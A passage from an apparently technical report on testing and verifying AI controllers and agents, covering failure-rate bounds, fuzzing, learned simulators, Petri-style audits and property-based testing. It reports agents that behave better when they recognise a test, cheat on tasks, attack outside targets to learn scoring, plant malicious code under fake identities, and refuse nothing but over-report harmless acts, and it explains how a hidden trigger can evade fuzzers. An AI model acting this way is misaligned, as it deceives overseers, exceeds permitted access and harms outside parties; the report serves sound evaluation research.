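Those results come from random fuzzing. A directed fuzzer builds on inputs that worked before, so its chance of finding a particular bug can rise as it runs. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that methods designed for random fuzzing greatly underestimate the remaining risk in directed fuzzing. An engineer who relied on them might need to test for orders of magnitude longer than the estimates suggest. The paper proposed two kinds of estimate for directed fuzzing. When Lee and Böhme tested both on eight programs, one was at least a hundred times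 too low on every program, and the other was usually much too high.

*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) is more sceptical, arguing that if 300 hours of fuzzing find nothing, nobody knows what to believe about the vulnerabilities that remain. Ecologists can estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching two samples and counting the fish that appear in both. This method is hard to apply to software because testers often can't tell whether two crashes have the same cause, and the tests aren't independent.

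Both objections are serious for directed fuzzing, but they matter less for random runs of the battery, because those runs are independent and the tester wants the failure rate, not the number of bugs. *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) also uses the chance that a user encounters a bug instead of the number of bugs. This handles bugs hidden behind other bugs. If only 1% of users get past a certain point in a program, at most 1% can encounter the bugs beyond it, however many there are.

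A failure rate is still the wrong measure if someone is trying to cause the failure. An attacker who knows of one input that defeats the controller will use it every time, even if that input would come up by chance only once in a billion runs.

### Fixing failures and testing again

Suppose a search finds 20 failures, and engineers change the controller until it passes in all 20 situations. Those 20 problems are then gone, but the passes are weak evidence about other situations, because the engineers used these cases to design the fix. In the extreme, a controller could store the right response to each of 10,000 test cases and fail everywhere else. The 3/*n* rule wouldn't apply to its 10,000 passes.

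A fix can also make a system worse overall, as extra training on the runway crossing did to TaxiNet. Engineers therefore need new random cases after each change, and they have to count every attempt. Suppose they try 20 versions of the controller, each with a failure rate of 0.03%, and test each on 10,000 new cases. Each version has a 5% chance of passing every case, so the chance that at least one version does is 64%. To keep the overall risk of a false clean result at 5%, they would have to limit the risk for each version to 0.25%. The bound then becomes 6/*n*, so each version needs twice as many runs to reach the same bound.

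Removing a failure from the record is another way to overstate safety. One failure in 10,000 random runs gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.047% on the failure rate. If the engineers fix the fault, delete that run and report the other 9,999 as clean, they will claim a bound of 0.03% for a controller they haven't tested since changing it.

Results from before a change may still be useful. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes extensions of conservative Bayesian inference that let safe operation before a change count as evidence afterwards. These extensions depend on assumptions, such as that the change is an improvement, and that assumption would have been false for TaxiNet's extra training. Old failures are also worth rerunning to check that none has come back.

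Similarly, if the testers adjust their search until it finds all 50 planted faults, they need new ones to measure its power.

### When testing becomes a sound bound

Random testing supports an upper bound on the probability of failure if the tester fixes the controller and the number of runs in advance, draws each run independently from the distribution in the specification, and uses a monitor that catches every failure. The bound can still be wrong if the sample contains unusually few failures by chance, but the tester can make that risk as small as one in a billion. Importance sampling can give an equally rigorous bound if its weights have a known maximum. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with a guarantee that holds after a finite number of runs.

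Testing can also stop depending on luck if the tester can prove a limit on how much the result changes between tests. Suppose the only thing that varies is the amount of generation lost, from 0 to 300 MW. The tester runs the controller at every multiple of 20 MW, and the lowest robustness value is 0.05. Every untested loss is within 10 MW of a tested one. If a proof shows that each extra megawatt changes the robustness value by at most 0.004, the value at an untested loss can be at most 0.04 lower than at the nearest tested one. It therefore stays above zero, so the 16 runs and the proof together show that the controller never fails in the model.

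Corso and colleagues call the distance from the most remote untested point to the nearest tested one the dispersion. Without the proof about how fast scores change, dispersion measures only how large the gaps are. The number of runs needed also grows quickly, and ten features with 16 values each would need over a trillion. A protective switch that trips at a precise threshold would make the proof impossible.

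The table places these results on the verifier ladder, whose levels run from 0 to 10.

| Evidence | What it supports, relative to the model | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Clean random runs | A bound of 3/*n* with 95% confidence | 3 by method; close to 9 if the risk of a lucky sample is tiny |
| Clean directed search | No failure rate; a probability of a remaining flaw if the tester knows the search's power and has a prior | 4 or 5 |
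| Importance sampling that can reach every failure | An estimate that is right in the long run but may be far too low after any finite search | 6 or 7 |
| Good–Turing estimate from random runs | An estimate of how much behaviour remains unseen | Close to 8 |
| Tests with a known dispersion | The size of the largest untested gap | 8 |
| Known dispersion, with a proved limit on how fast scores change | No failures | 9 |

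The ladder ranks random tests below fuzzing, which is the right order for finding failures. But random tests are better for making a claim about the failure rate, because they support a bound on it, which a fuzzing campaign that finds nothing usually doesn't. A team could use directed search to find and fix as many failures as possible, then bound the rate of those that remain with random runs it hasn't used for anything else.

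### Allowing for errors in the model

Every figure in the table, like any proof, assumes that the world model is right. Suppose the model has a 0.0001 chance of being wrong at each step. A two-minute run of the battery with a step every 0.12 seconds has 1,000 steps. By Dalrymple and colleagues' formula, the chance that the model is right throughout, and so that a proof or bound based on it applies to the run, is at least 0.9999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 90%.

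The remaining 9.5% is much larger than the gap between proof and testing. If the verifier has proved that the controller never fails in the model, the probability of a failure on the real grid is at most 9.5%. If the tester has only 10,000 clean random runs, the upper bound is 9.5% plus 0.03%. Halving the chance of a modelling error would lower the 9.5% to about 4.9%, so clean runs in the better model would give a stronger result than a proof in the original one.

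These are worst-case figures, because they count every modelling error as a failure of the controller, though many errors would be harmless. Errors also tend to occur together, which makes a run without any error more likely than the formula predicts. For example, a model that is wrong about the battery's response time is wrong in every step that depends on it.

A proof becomes more valuable as the model improves. If an over-approximate model had a one-in-100-million chance of excluding the truth at each step, modelling errors would add 0.001% to the risk over the whole run. The 0.03% risk left by testing would then be larger, and reducing it to 0.001% would take about 300,000 clean runs.

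## Which failures would a simulated search miss?

The bounds on the battery controller's failure rate cover only failures that the specification describes, and they hold only if the controller behaves the same way in tests as on the real grid. A simulated search can run for years without finding a failure that the specification omits or that occurs only on the real grid.

### Harms that nobody wrote down

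Suppose the battery's specification limits only the grid's frequency, but charging and discharging in quick succession can overheat the cells and start a fire. If the frequency stays close to 50 Hz during such a run, the monitor gives the run a high robustness value, and the search moves away from it to look for lower values.

An engineer who later thinks of fires can add a temperature limit and rescore the saved runs, provided the world model includes temperature. If it doesn't, the saved runs contain no temperatures, and no search inside the model can reveal the fire risk.

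Proofs have the same limitation. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip, a file-compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data. The tester gave the code to a Claude agent without the theorems or documentation, because the agent might give up if it knew the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, completing more than 105 million runs. It found no memory errors in the verified code but found two bugs elsewhere.

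One bug was in the code that reads ZIP file headers, a part of the library the developers had proved nothing about. The header of a 156-byte file can list the size of its contents as billions of gigabytes, and lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory without checking the figure, which crashed the program.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24. If *n* is the largest number that 64 bits can hold, the sum wraps round to 23, so the runtime reserves 23 bytes and then tries to read in far more data than they can hold. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026, and every proof about a running Lean program assumed that this code worked.

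Fuzzing caught both bugs because it ran the compiled program and watched for crashes and memory errors, which the theorem about compression doesn't cover. A search inside a formal model of lean-zip, with that theorem as its specification, would have missed them. Testers of the battery could likewise run the controller's compiled code on its real hardware and check whether it crashes or stops responding. These checks are easy to run because they need no world model, but they wouldn't detect a fire.

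Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers the broader objection that no formal specification will capture what people mean by safety. Part of the answer is that counterexamples can expose gaps in a specification as well as faults in a policy. An AI assistant could look for cases that the specification allows but that would surprise its writers. For the battery, it might present a run in which the frequency stays between 49.9 and 50.1 Hz while the battery switches between charging and discharging ten times a second. An engineer would see that the specification needed another limit.

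Existing search algorithms could help with this. The tester would keep the robustness value above zero and search for extremes in everything else the harness records, such as the hottest cell or the fastest switching. An engineer who then spends two minutes on each run can review about 240 in a working day, so the assistant has to choose the runs well. Ammann describes what such assistants could do but reports no results from using them. They could show only harms that the model can represent.

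Ammann also suggests writing conservative specifications that define which states the system may enter. A rule requiring every recorded quantity to stay within its normal range would have caught the overheating even if nobody had thought of fire. It would also reject many harmless runs, as the DNA specification rejects some gene therapies.

### Triggers too rare to sample

Suppose the controller switches the battery off if the last eight bits of each of the first five frequency readings after an outage match a stored pattern, and otherwise works perfectly. Those 40 bits have 2<sup>40</sup> combinations, so if all are equally likely, a random run has about a 1 in 1.1 trillion chance of triggering the failure. Even 105 million runs, as many as the fuzzers made on lean-zip, would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. At one second per simulation, 1.1 trillion runs would take about 35,000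 years.

Robustness values wouldn't help, because a run in which four of the five readings match looks like any other. A white-box fuzzer might do better by watching the program compare the readings with the pattern. If the program checks one reading at a time, the fuzzer needs at most 256 tries for each, or 1,280 in total. But a programmer can hide the trigger by scrambling all 40 bits together before the comparison, so that a partial match looks the same as no match.

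Accidental faults are rarely this specific, but an untrusted author could choose such a condition and later arrange for it to occur. Research on backdoors shows that people who train neural networks can hide similar triggers in them.

A proof of safety has to cover every pattern of readings the world model allows, however rare. If the model allows all patterns, no valid proof exists for this controller, so proof gating would block it even if the verifier never found the trigger. Sampling would pass the controller if it never drew the trigger. Proving safety may be feasible for a small controller, but the proof would still miss a trigger that arrived by a route the model leaves out, such as a maintenance port.

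### Policies that recognise a test

An AI agent that can tell a simulation from reality could behave well in every simulated run and badly after release, even if nobody planted a trigger in it. Dalrymple and colleagues raised this concern in 2024.

Current models are fairly good at telling evaluations from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of both and asked which were which. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. Needham and colleagues (2025) found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agents' tasks, but they used different transcripts, so the two sets of figures don't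 show a trend.

Those scores measure ability, and a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, looks for unprompted remarks in a model's written reasoning. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that the 2025 model GPT-5 showed awareness of an alignment test in 14% of samples. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives Apollo's results for a much newer model. Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the high setting. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in these tests were not substantial evidence about its alignment.

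Models' written remarks probably understate how often they recognise a test. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos 5 doesn't always verbalise this awareness. Researchers can look for unstated awareness in a model's internal activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier separated test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7.

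Anthropic uses internal signals to check whether recognising a test affects what a model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that these signals linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Another model judged whether there was a link. The post criticises Anthropic for not saying whether awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

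*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that measured such a change. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task that offered a chance to cheat, but in 7% when the prompt began by calling the task part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. The older Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. These results come from one environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

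However, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that all six models they studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in safety tests than in similar real tasks. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed its success rate substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the evaluation's purpose had opposite effects.

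The two experiments' results may be compatible. The sentence peralice added revealed part of the test's purpose, and Fable 5.2 may differ from the models Hsu and Arnesen studied. In a simulated search, the agent may easily guess the purpose, because repeated runs give it a chance to break the same rule.

Agents can also take extreme measures to find out about a test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked the company Hugging Face, and that their main aim seemed to be to learn how the scoring worked.

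If an agent does behave better when it recognises a simulation, running more simulations won't correct the error in its estimated failure rate. Suppose an agent breaks a rule once in 1,000 real tasks, but recognises 99% of simulated tasks and never breaks the rule in those. It then fails about once in 100,000 simulated tasks. There is about a 90% chance that 10,000 random runs will show no failures, and the tester will then report a failure rate below 0.03% when the true rate is 0.1%.

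### Why a formal model is easy to recognise

One remedy is to make tests more like real use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a method that takes real conversations, with identifying details removed, and has the new model continue them. OpenAI applied this to Astra with more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, using a language model to imitate the responses of software tools. A judge model was then given pairs of real and simulated continuations and asked to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the imitation were perfect.

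Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these simulations, compared with 0.76% of the original conversations. The 0.76% figure comes from a mixture of other models, so part of the difference may be due to Astra itself rather than flaws in the simulation.

A formal world model starts much further from reality. An over-approximate model of a grid operator's inbox might allow up to 20 messages an hour, each of them a request, a report or a complaint. That could be enough for a proof, but the test harness has to turn "a complaint" into an actual email, with a sender, a history and a reason for being annoyed. Any made-up detail could reveal that the situation is a test, for example if the sender's company doesn't exist.

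The model also allows things that never happen, such as demand that jumps between two extremes ten times a second. An agent that knows how grids behave could take this as a sign that the grid isn't real.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an agent, Astra, in simulated cybersecurity tasks in which language models imitated every tool. According to OpenAI, Astra frequently considered that its surroundings might be simulated and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in the simulation. A simulation generated from a coarse formal model would probably contain more errors, although these tests didn't use one.

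A directed search gives the agent another clue that it is being tested, because it produces dangerous situations far more often than they occur naturally. If an agent thinks there is a 1% chance that it is in a test, and then meets a situation that is 100 times as common in tests as in real use, it should raise its estimate to about 50% by Bayes' rule. A second, independent such situation should raise it to 99%. Testers could draw situations at their natural rates instead, but they would need far more runs to find a rare failure.

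An agent that recognises a simulation might also misbehave there in ways it wouldn't in reality. In the AISI tests, Astra attacked simulated outside targets, and AISI doesn't yet know how much Astra's suspicion that they were simulated influenced it. If Astra attacks only targets it correctly believes are fake, the tests are weaker evidence that it would attack real ones. But AISI also points to earlier incidents in which other companies' models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated and then went beyond their permitted tasks. An agent that is careless in simulations could therefore do real damage if it mistakes a real environment for a simulated one.

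These problems are much smaller for the battery controller, which reacts only to measurements that a simulator can reproduce. Its author could still have added a check for signs of simulation, such as a frequency that starts at exactly 50 Hz in every run. Testers can counter that check by replaying recordings from the real grid. A small program may also be simple enough to read or verify in full, but nobody can list all the details that a general agent might use to recognise a test.

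### People and open environments

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes the machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich, who argues that nobody can prove safety in an open environment, one in which nobody can list everything that might happen. He says a proof would require a perfect measure of what the model doesn't know.

Ammann accepts part of this objection. The approach is less suited to problems that depend on individual people's actions, unless those actions average out, as they often do in electricity demand. Suppose a million households each use 1 kilowatt on average, with a standard deviation of 1 kilowatt, and vary independently. Their total demand is 1,000 MW with a standard deviation of only 1 MW. Households don't vary independently when many people put the kettle on after a football match, but the grid operator has records of such evenings.

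One engineer's response to an email from an AI agent doesn't average out. An over-approximate model could allow the engineer to do anything, including handing over a password or ignoring an alarm. The verifier then couldn't prove most agents safe, and a search would return many failures that depend on the engineer behaving absurdly. If the modellers allow only sensible reactions, they may exclude what a tired or frightened person would do.

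The agent's side of the conversation is just as hard to cover. A message of 100 characters, using only letters and spaces, has about 10<sup>143</sup> versions. A search can try only a tiny fraction of them, and without a good model of the engineer, it can't reliably tell which wording would be persuasive.

The specification is also weakest here. In the AISI tests, Astra tried to get malicious code into simulated open-source projects. It created fake identities, and in some cases it first made legitimate contributions to win the developers' trust. Fixing a bug is normally good, so a monitor that checked those contributions one at a time would not flag them. A formal rule against deceiving the developers would have to define what they believe and which actions would mislead them.

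A rule about access is much easier to write. When AISI's instructions didn't specify whether internet access was allowed, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions prohibited access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. A monitor can check such a rule from a log of the agent's connections, without a model of anyone's beliefs. But the rule wouldn't cover an agent that manipulated someone it was allowed to contact.

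## Would learned simulators and automated red-teaming do the job more cheaply?

Developers can already look for unsafe behaviour without a formal world model. Robot and car makers train neural networks to generate the test environment, AI companies use language models to simulate the user and the environment, and programmers check simple properties of their code on thousands of generated inputs. A test harness built on a formal model would take more work to set up, so it is worth building only if it finds failures these tools miss or supports conclusions they can't.

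### Testing robots in generated video

A learned simulator learns from recordings how the world responds, so nobody has to write equations for how something like a crumpled lunch bag behaves. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Google DeepMind built to test its robot policies. The team took Veo 2, a model that generates video from text, and trained it further on robot data. The simulator takes an image of the scene and the arm movements the policy has chosen, and generates what the robot's four cameras would show next. The policy reacts to the new images, and the loop continues for eight seconds. People then watch the video and mark it as a success or a failure.

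The team ran eight versions of a policy in the simulator and on real two-armed robots. The simulator ranked the versions accurately, but it predicted lower success rates than the real robots achieved.

New tests take little work to make because an image editor can add a soft toy or a pink brush to the first picture. The team recreated such scenes in the real world and ran more than 1,600 real trials in all. For the best policy, the simulator predicted that unfamiliar objects would cause the most trouble, new backgrounds less, and soft toys on the table least. The predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The videos also showed why the policy failed. When told to put the brush in a bowl, the robot went for a banana, a more familiar object.

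Choromanski and colleagues then searched for unsafe behaviour by generating scenes that contained a hazard and an ambiguous request. In one video, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the robot's gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors still lying on it. The team staged both scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way. They don't report how many simulated failures they tried to reproduce, or how many real failures the simulator missed, so readers can't calculate the simulator's precision or recall.

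### Why a high correlation isn't enough

Newer simulators match real success rates more closely. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88, *ProWorld* (2026) reports 0.95 across three policies and four tasks, and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.98 across six policies.

The 0.98 comes from an easier test, in which the simulator received the whole sequence of actions from each of 90 sessions per policy, so no policy had to react to the generated images. A tester trying a new situation has no such sequence, because the policy has to choose its actions as the scene unfolds.

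A simulator's predictions can also correlate highly with real results while getting failure rates badly wrong. Suppose three policies succeed in 40%, 60% and 80% of real trials, and the simulator predicts 20%, 30% and 40%. The correlation is 1, but the simulator predicts that the best policy will fail 60% of the time, when it really fails 20% of the time.

An error in that direction is at least on the safe side. Some simulators err in the opposite direction and show the robot completing a task that it would really have failed. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that existing simulators tended to show success after a failed grasp. Its own simulator cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a conventional simulator rather than real robots. An error of seven points matters little when comparing a policy that succeeds 30% of the time with one that succeeds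 70% of the time, but it is over 200 times the 0.03% failure rate that 10,000 runs without a failure could rule out for the battery controller.

Errors also build up over time. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 324,000 short segments of simulated robot video, joined into longer runs. Over 40 seconds, many simulators that began plausibly lost track of the camera position or showed one object turning into another. A memory of earlier frames reduced the drift in one model but didn't remove it. The paper also found that some standard measures of video quality are misleading here, because a simulator that shows a frozen picture and doesn't respond to the robot scores well on visual stability.

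A directed search may make the errors worse. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misjudge a policy that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the simulation. A search algorithm looks for unusual states, so it is likely to find those flaws and report them as failures of the policy.

Learned simulators can also have difficulty predicting what happens when a tester deliberately changes the conditions. Zou points out that a model may learn that poor visibility goes together with collisions without learning what happens if visibility alone gets worse, which is what a tester who adds fog needs to know.

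Hand-built simulators aren't necessarily better. *PolaRiS* (2025) reports that nearly all the policies tested scored between 90% and 95% on Libero, a conventional benchmark, although some performed well in reality and others poorly. The paper's method builds a simulated copy of a particular real scene, and the resulting scores closely followed real performance. In the same experiments, video models weren't yet reliable enough for varied real-world tasks, but the experiments predate the 2026 simulators.

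Learned simulators can save much of the human work that real trials require. Ma and colleagues cite a project in which 2,500 real robot trials took 100 hours of human work. At that speed, the three million failure-free runs needed to show that a failure rate is below one in a million would take 120,000 hours. A learned simulator could generate the runs with almost no human work, but its own errors would be far larger than one in a million.

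### Generated roads

Learned simulators play a bigger role in self-driving cars, because the events that matter most are rare on real roads. Waymo (2026) adapted Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes, to produce matching camera and lidar data (lidar measures distance with lasers). Engineers can change a scene by altering the car's route, moving other road users or typing a description. They can replay a recorded drive and ask whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way. They can also generate rare events, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

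Waymo's announcement includes no figures on how well results in these simulated scenes predict results on the road. Such figures would be hard to get for a scene with an elephant, because the simulator is meant to create events that Waymo's cars have never recorded. The scene may look realistic even if the elephant's movements are not.

One way to limit this is to generate only the images. The survey describes OmniDreams, which produces a car's sensor data inside AlpaSim, a driving simulator that handles the traffic and physics. A monitor could then get the distance to the next car from AlpaSim's records, rather than estimating it from a video, and apply a temporal-logic rule to it.

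### Language models that play the environment

Testing an AI agent that reads email and runs commands requires a simulated office, which another language model can improvise. Anthropic released free software for this, called Petri, in October 2025. The tester writes a short description of a situation. A model called the auditor invents the details, plays the user and makes up the output of every tool the agent uses. The auditor can rewind the conversation and try something else, much as a tree search returns to an earlier state. A judge model then scores the transcript for traits such as deception and power-seeking.

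In the first trial, 14 models went through 111 situations. Several models tried to report their fictional employer for wrongdoing, some even when the supposed offence was harmless, such as dumping clean water in the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Few people writing a formal specification would have thought of a rule against reporting harmless acts.

Petri explores widely, while its companion tool, Bloom, measures one behaviour in depth (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). The tester describes a behaviour, and models work out what it involves, write scenarios that might provoke it, play them out and score each transcript from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of transcripts that score at least 7. The team built tests for four behaviours and ran them on 16 models within a few days.

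Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models sabotage AI research. In 2026 Anthropic merged Bloom into Petri and handed the project to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute values depend on how many of the 181 situations could provoke the behaviour, and that number is largely arbitrary. The scores are therefore not failure rates. Making the situations more realistic also involved a trade-off, because some models missed the opportunities for misbehaviour when the developers hid them among more ordinary material.

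Testers can make a test environment more realistic by using parts of a real product. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* runs the agent inside real coding tools, with the tools' actual instructions to the model. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real instructions, tool definitions and code. This raised the audits' "realism win rate", a measure of how hard they are to tell from real use, from 4.6% to 32.8%, but an agent could still notice many signs that it was being tested.

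### How often the judge is wrong

A monitor for the battery compares a number with a limit, so its errors can come only from the measurements or the formula. A judge model has to interpret its input and can misinterpret it. The table shows how closely some of these judges agreed with people.

| Judge's task | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Scoring 40 Bloom transcripts for the behaviour under test | Rank correlation of 0.86 for the best judge and 0.75 for the next |
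| Deciding whether a chatbot's response broke a given rule, in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) | 86.7%, compared with 88.9% between two people |
| Rating simulated robot videos on a four-point scale, in the study by Ma and colleagues | 87.8% exact agreement, and over 99% within one point |

These judges are nearly as consistent as people in some tasks, but that isn't enough for rare failures. If an agent breaks a rule in 10 of 1,000 runs, a judge that classifies 86.7% of both good and bad runs correctly will flag about nine violations and 132 harmless runs. Only 6% of the flagged runs will be real violations, and a tester who counted every flag as a violation would report a failure rate of 14% instead of 1%. The judge still saves work, because a person can read the 141 flagged transcripts instead of all 1,000.

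*Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* gives an example of this extra reading. The post describes 160 audits that looked for sabotage by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. None revealed clear sabotage, but checking the flagged transcripts took a lot of work because so many were false alarms. In one, the model left out a test score that would have triggered a safety threshold. On a close reading, its instructions allowed this because the score was an outlier, and the model had disclosed it in its report. In other cases, the auditor had nudged the model towards sabotage.

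Model judges do better when the rule is concrete. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared them with three human annotators on 200 runs by coding agents. The judges agreed strongly with the annotators about whether an agent had read forbidden files, damaged its environment or used too many resources. They did worse at judging whether an agent had followed its instructions, because that meant tracking everything it did through a long log. Ordinary code can check many of the concrete rules without a judge, such as the rule about internet access in AISI's tests.

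Planted faults give some idea of how many problems these tools find. Gupta and colleagues gave models secret instructions to behave oddly in one of ten ways. Bloom separated nine of the ten from normal models. The exception was self-promotion, which the normal model showed just as often. But Bloom had a description of the odd behaviour each time, so the result doesn't show how often it would find a flaw that nobody had described. Results also depended on which model played the environment. With GPT-5 in that role, one planted behaviour barely appeared.

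### Testing properties instead of a full specification

Property-based testing needs neither a simulated world nor a complete specification. A programmer states a property that should always hold, such as "decoding an encoded message returns the original", and a library generates inputs that might break it. Amazon used tests of this kind on the parts of Cedar that had no formal model. Hypothesis, the main library for Python, is used by about a million developers, according to its maintainer, Zac Hatfield-Dodds.

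Thinking of good properties used to be the hard part, but language models can now do much of it. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025), an agent read 100 popular Python packages, proposed properties and tested them with Hypothesis. It produced 984 bug reports for $5,474 in model fees. One bug made NumPy, a widely used numerical library, sometimes return negative numbers from a distribution that allows only positive ones. The maintainers accepted a fix.

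The team reviewed a random sample of 50 higher-scoring reports and judged 56% valid, which implies a cost of about $10 per real bug. That figure excludes the time people spend on invalid reports. The two reviewers also often disagreed before discussing a case. Some disputes were about what the program was meant to do. The agent found that a date library placed Easter on days other than Sunday, but the maintainers replied that this was intended because the function can use a different calendar system.

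A written statement of purpose would settle many such disputes. *Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 applications that AI agents had built from written requirements. One tester agent derived the properties to check from the code alone, while another had to write its properties from the requirements before it could open the code.

| | Properties from the requirements first | Properties from the code alone |
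|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 566 | 1,384 |
| Likely bugs found | 126 | 113 |
| Found by this method only | 56 | 43 |

Only 70 of the 169 bugs were found by both methods. The bugs found only from the requirements were mostly failures to do what users had been promised. For example, if someone asked to follow a private account that later became public, the request stayed pending forever. Bugs found only from the code were more often crashes on malformed input. All of these bugs are probable rather than confirmed, because a language model decided which failed tests showed real bugs, except for a sample of 25 that people checked and confirmed.

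A chat application's code contained two conflicting versions of the rule on whether a member may remove someone of equal rank. Both methods detected the conflict. The requirements allow the removal, but the fix proposed from the code alone would have forbidden it.

### Does a formal world model only move the problem?

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who also worked on the study of Python packages, argues against much of the case for formal world models. He distinguishes properties that should hold, a specification of what a system does, the implementation, and reality. There is a difficult gap between each and the next. Hypothesis avoids one gap by checking properties directly against the implementation.

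In his view, guaranteed-safe AI shifts the hard problem from showing that the AI system is safe to showing that the world model matches reality and that the verification is sound. He would rather developers did threat modelling directly, asking what harms people are worried about and why each one would or wouldn't happen. His example is a proposal to make DNA synthesisers prove that their products are safe for humans, which he says would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

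Hatfield-Dodds also argues that even a small language model has far too many weights for formal tools to analyse. The testing fallback avoids this problem because it doesn't analyse the weights. But his point about reality applies to tests as much as to proofs, since neither can reveal what the world model omits.

Threat modelling can catch such omissions, because a team that asks how a battery might hurt someone will probably think of fire. It is also much quicker than writing a world model.

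However, a list of threats doesn't settle which ones are real. The team may worry about a large outage combined with slow readings, but only a calculation can show whether the frequency falls to 49.6 Hz or 49.4. That calculation requires some model of the grid, because nobody can cause thousands of outages on a real one. Hypothesis doesn't need a model because programmers can run the actual program. The argument against formal models is strong for things that science understands poorly and weaker for grids, though an ordinary engineering simulator might be enough there. Hatfield-Dodds himself favours a mix of methods, and he objects mainly to exaggerated claims for formal ones.

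### What a formal harness adds

The table compares the tools on the features that a formal harness might offer.

| | Formal harness | Learned simulator | Language-model environment | Property-based testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How it detects a failure | A program applies a written formula | A person or model usually watches a video | A model reads a transcript | A program applies a written property |
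| Probability of each situation | Known if the model assigns one | Implicit in the training data | Unknown | Chosen by the tester for finding bugs |
| Exact replay | Yes, from the recorded random numbers | Possible if the tester saves the random noise | Only approximate | Yes, if the program itself gives repeatable results |
| Use with another policy | Any policy with the same inputs and outputs | Less reliable for unfamiliar policies | Almost any language model | Often needs new properties |
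| Path to a proof | Yes | No established one | No | For some programs |

Most of these advantages don't depend on formal proof. TaxiNet's testers had a written criterion, known probabilities and stored settings, and they used an ordinary flight simulator. Property-based testing also offers an auditable criterion. Shukla and colleagues' agent keeps a plain-language list of what it tested, which a reviewer can compare with the requirements without reading code.

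A model written for proofs may even be worse for estimating probabilities than an ordinary simulator that uses measured outage frequencies, because the model may give only a range.

A clearer advantage of formal world models over language-model environments is that they can replay the same scenario. By default, Petri's auditor generates a new environment each time, so five repeats of a scenario are closer to five different tests on the same topic. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* describes a partial remedy, a detailed plan that fixes the files, tools and instructions in advance. This makes repeats comparable, although the auditor sometimes departs from the plan. Writing such a plan takes much less work than building a formal model of an office.

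The hardest advantage to get from the other tools is a path from testing to proof. A team can use the same model and specification to search the battery's model for failures, fix them, and then try to prove that none remain. Generating more videos can't lead to such a proof. For software, though, moving from testing to proof doesn't require a world model, because Hypothesis can already pass some properties to a solver that tries to verify them for every input.

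### The best tool for each domain

For electricity grids, a hand-written simulator with a formal specification looks like the strongest option. The equations are well known and the quantities are easy to measure, so a learned simulator would mainly help by running faster. Grids are also where engineers have the best chance of moving from tests to a proof.

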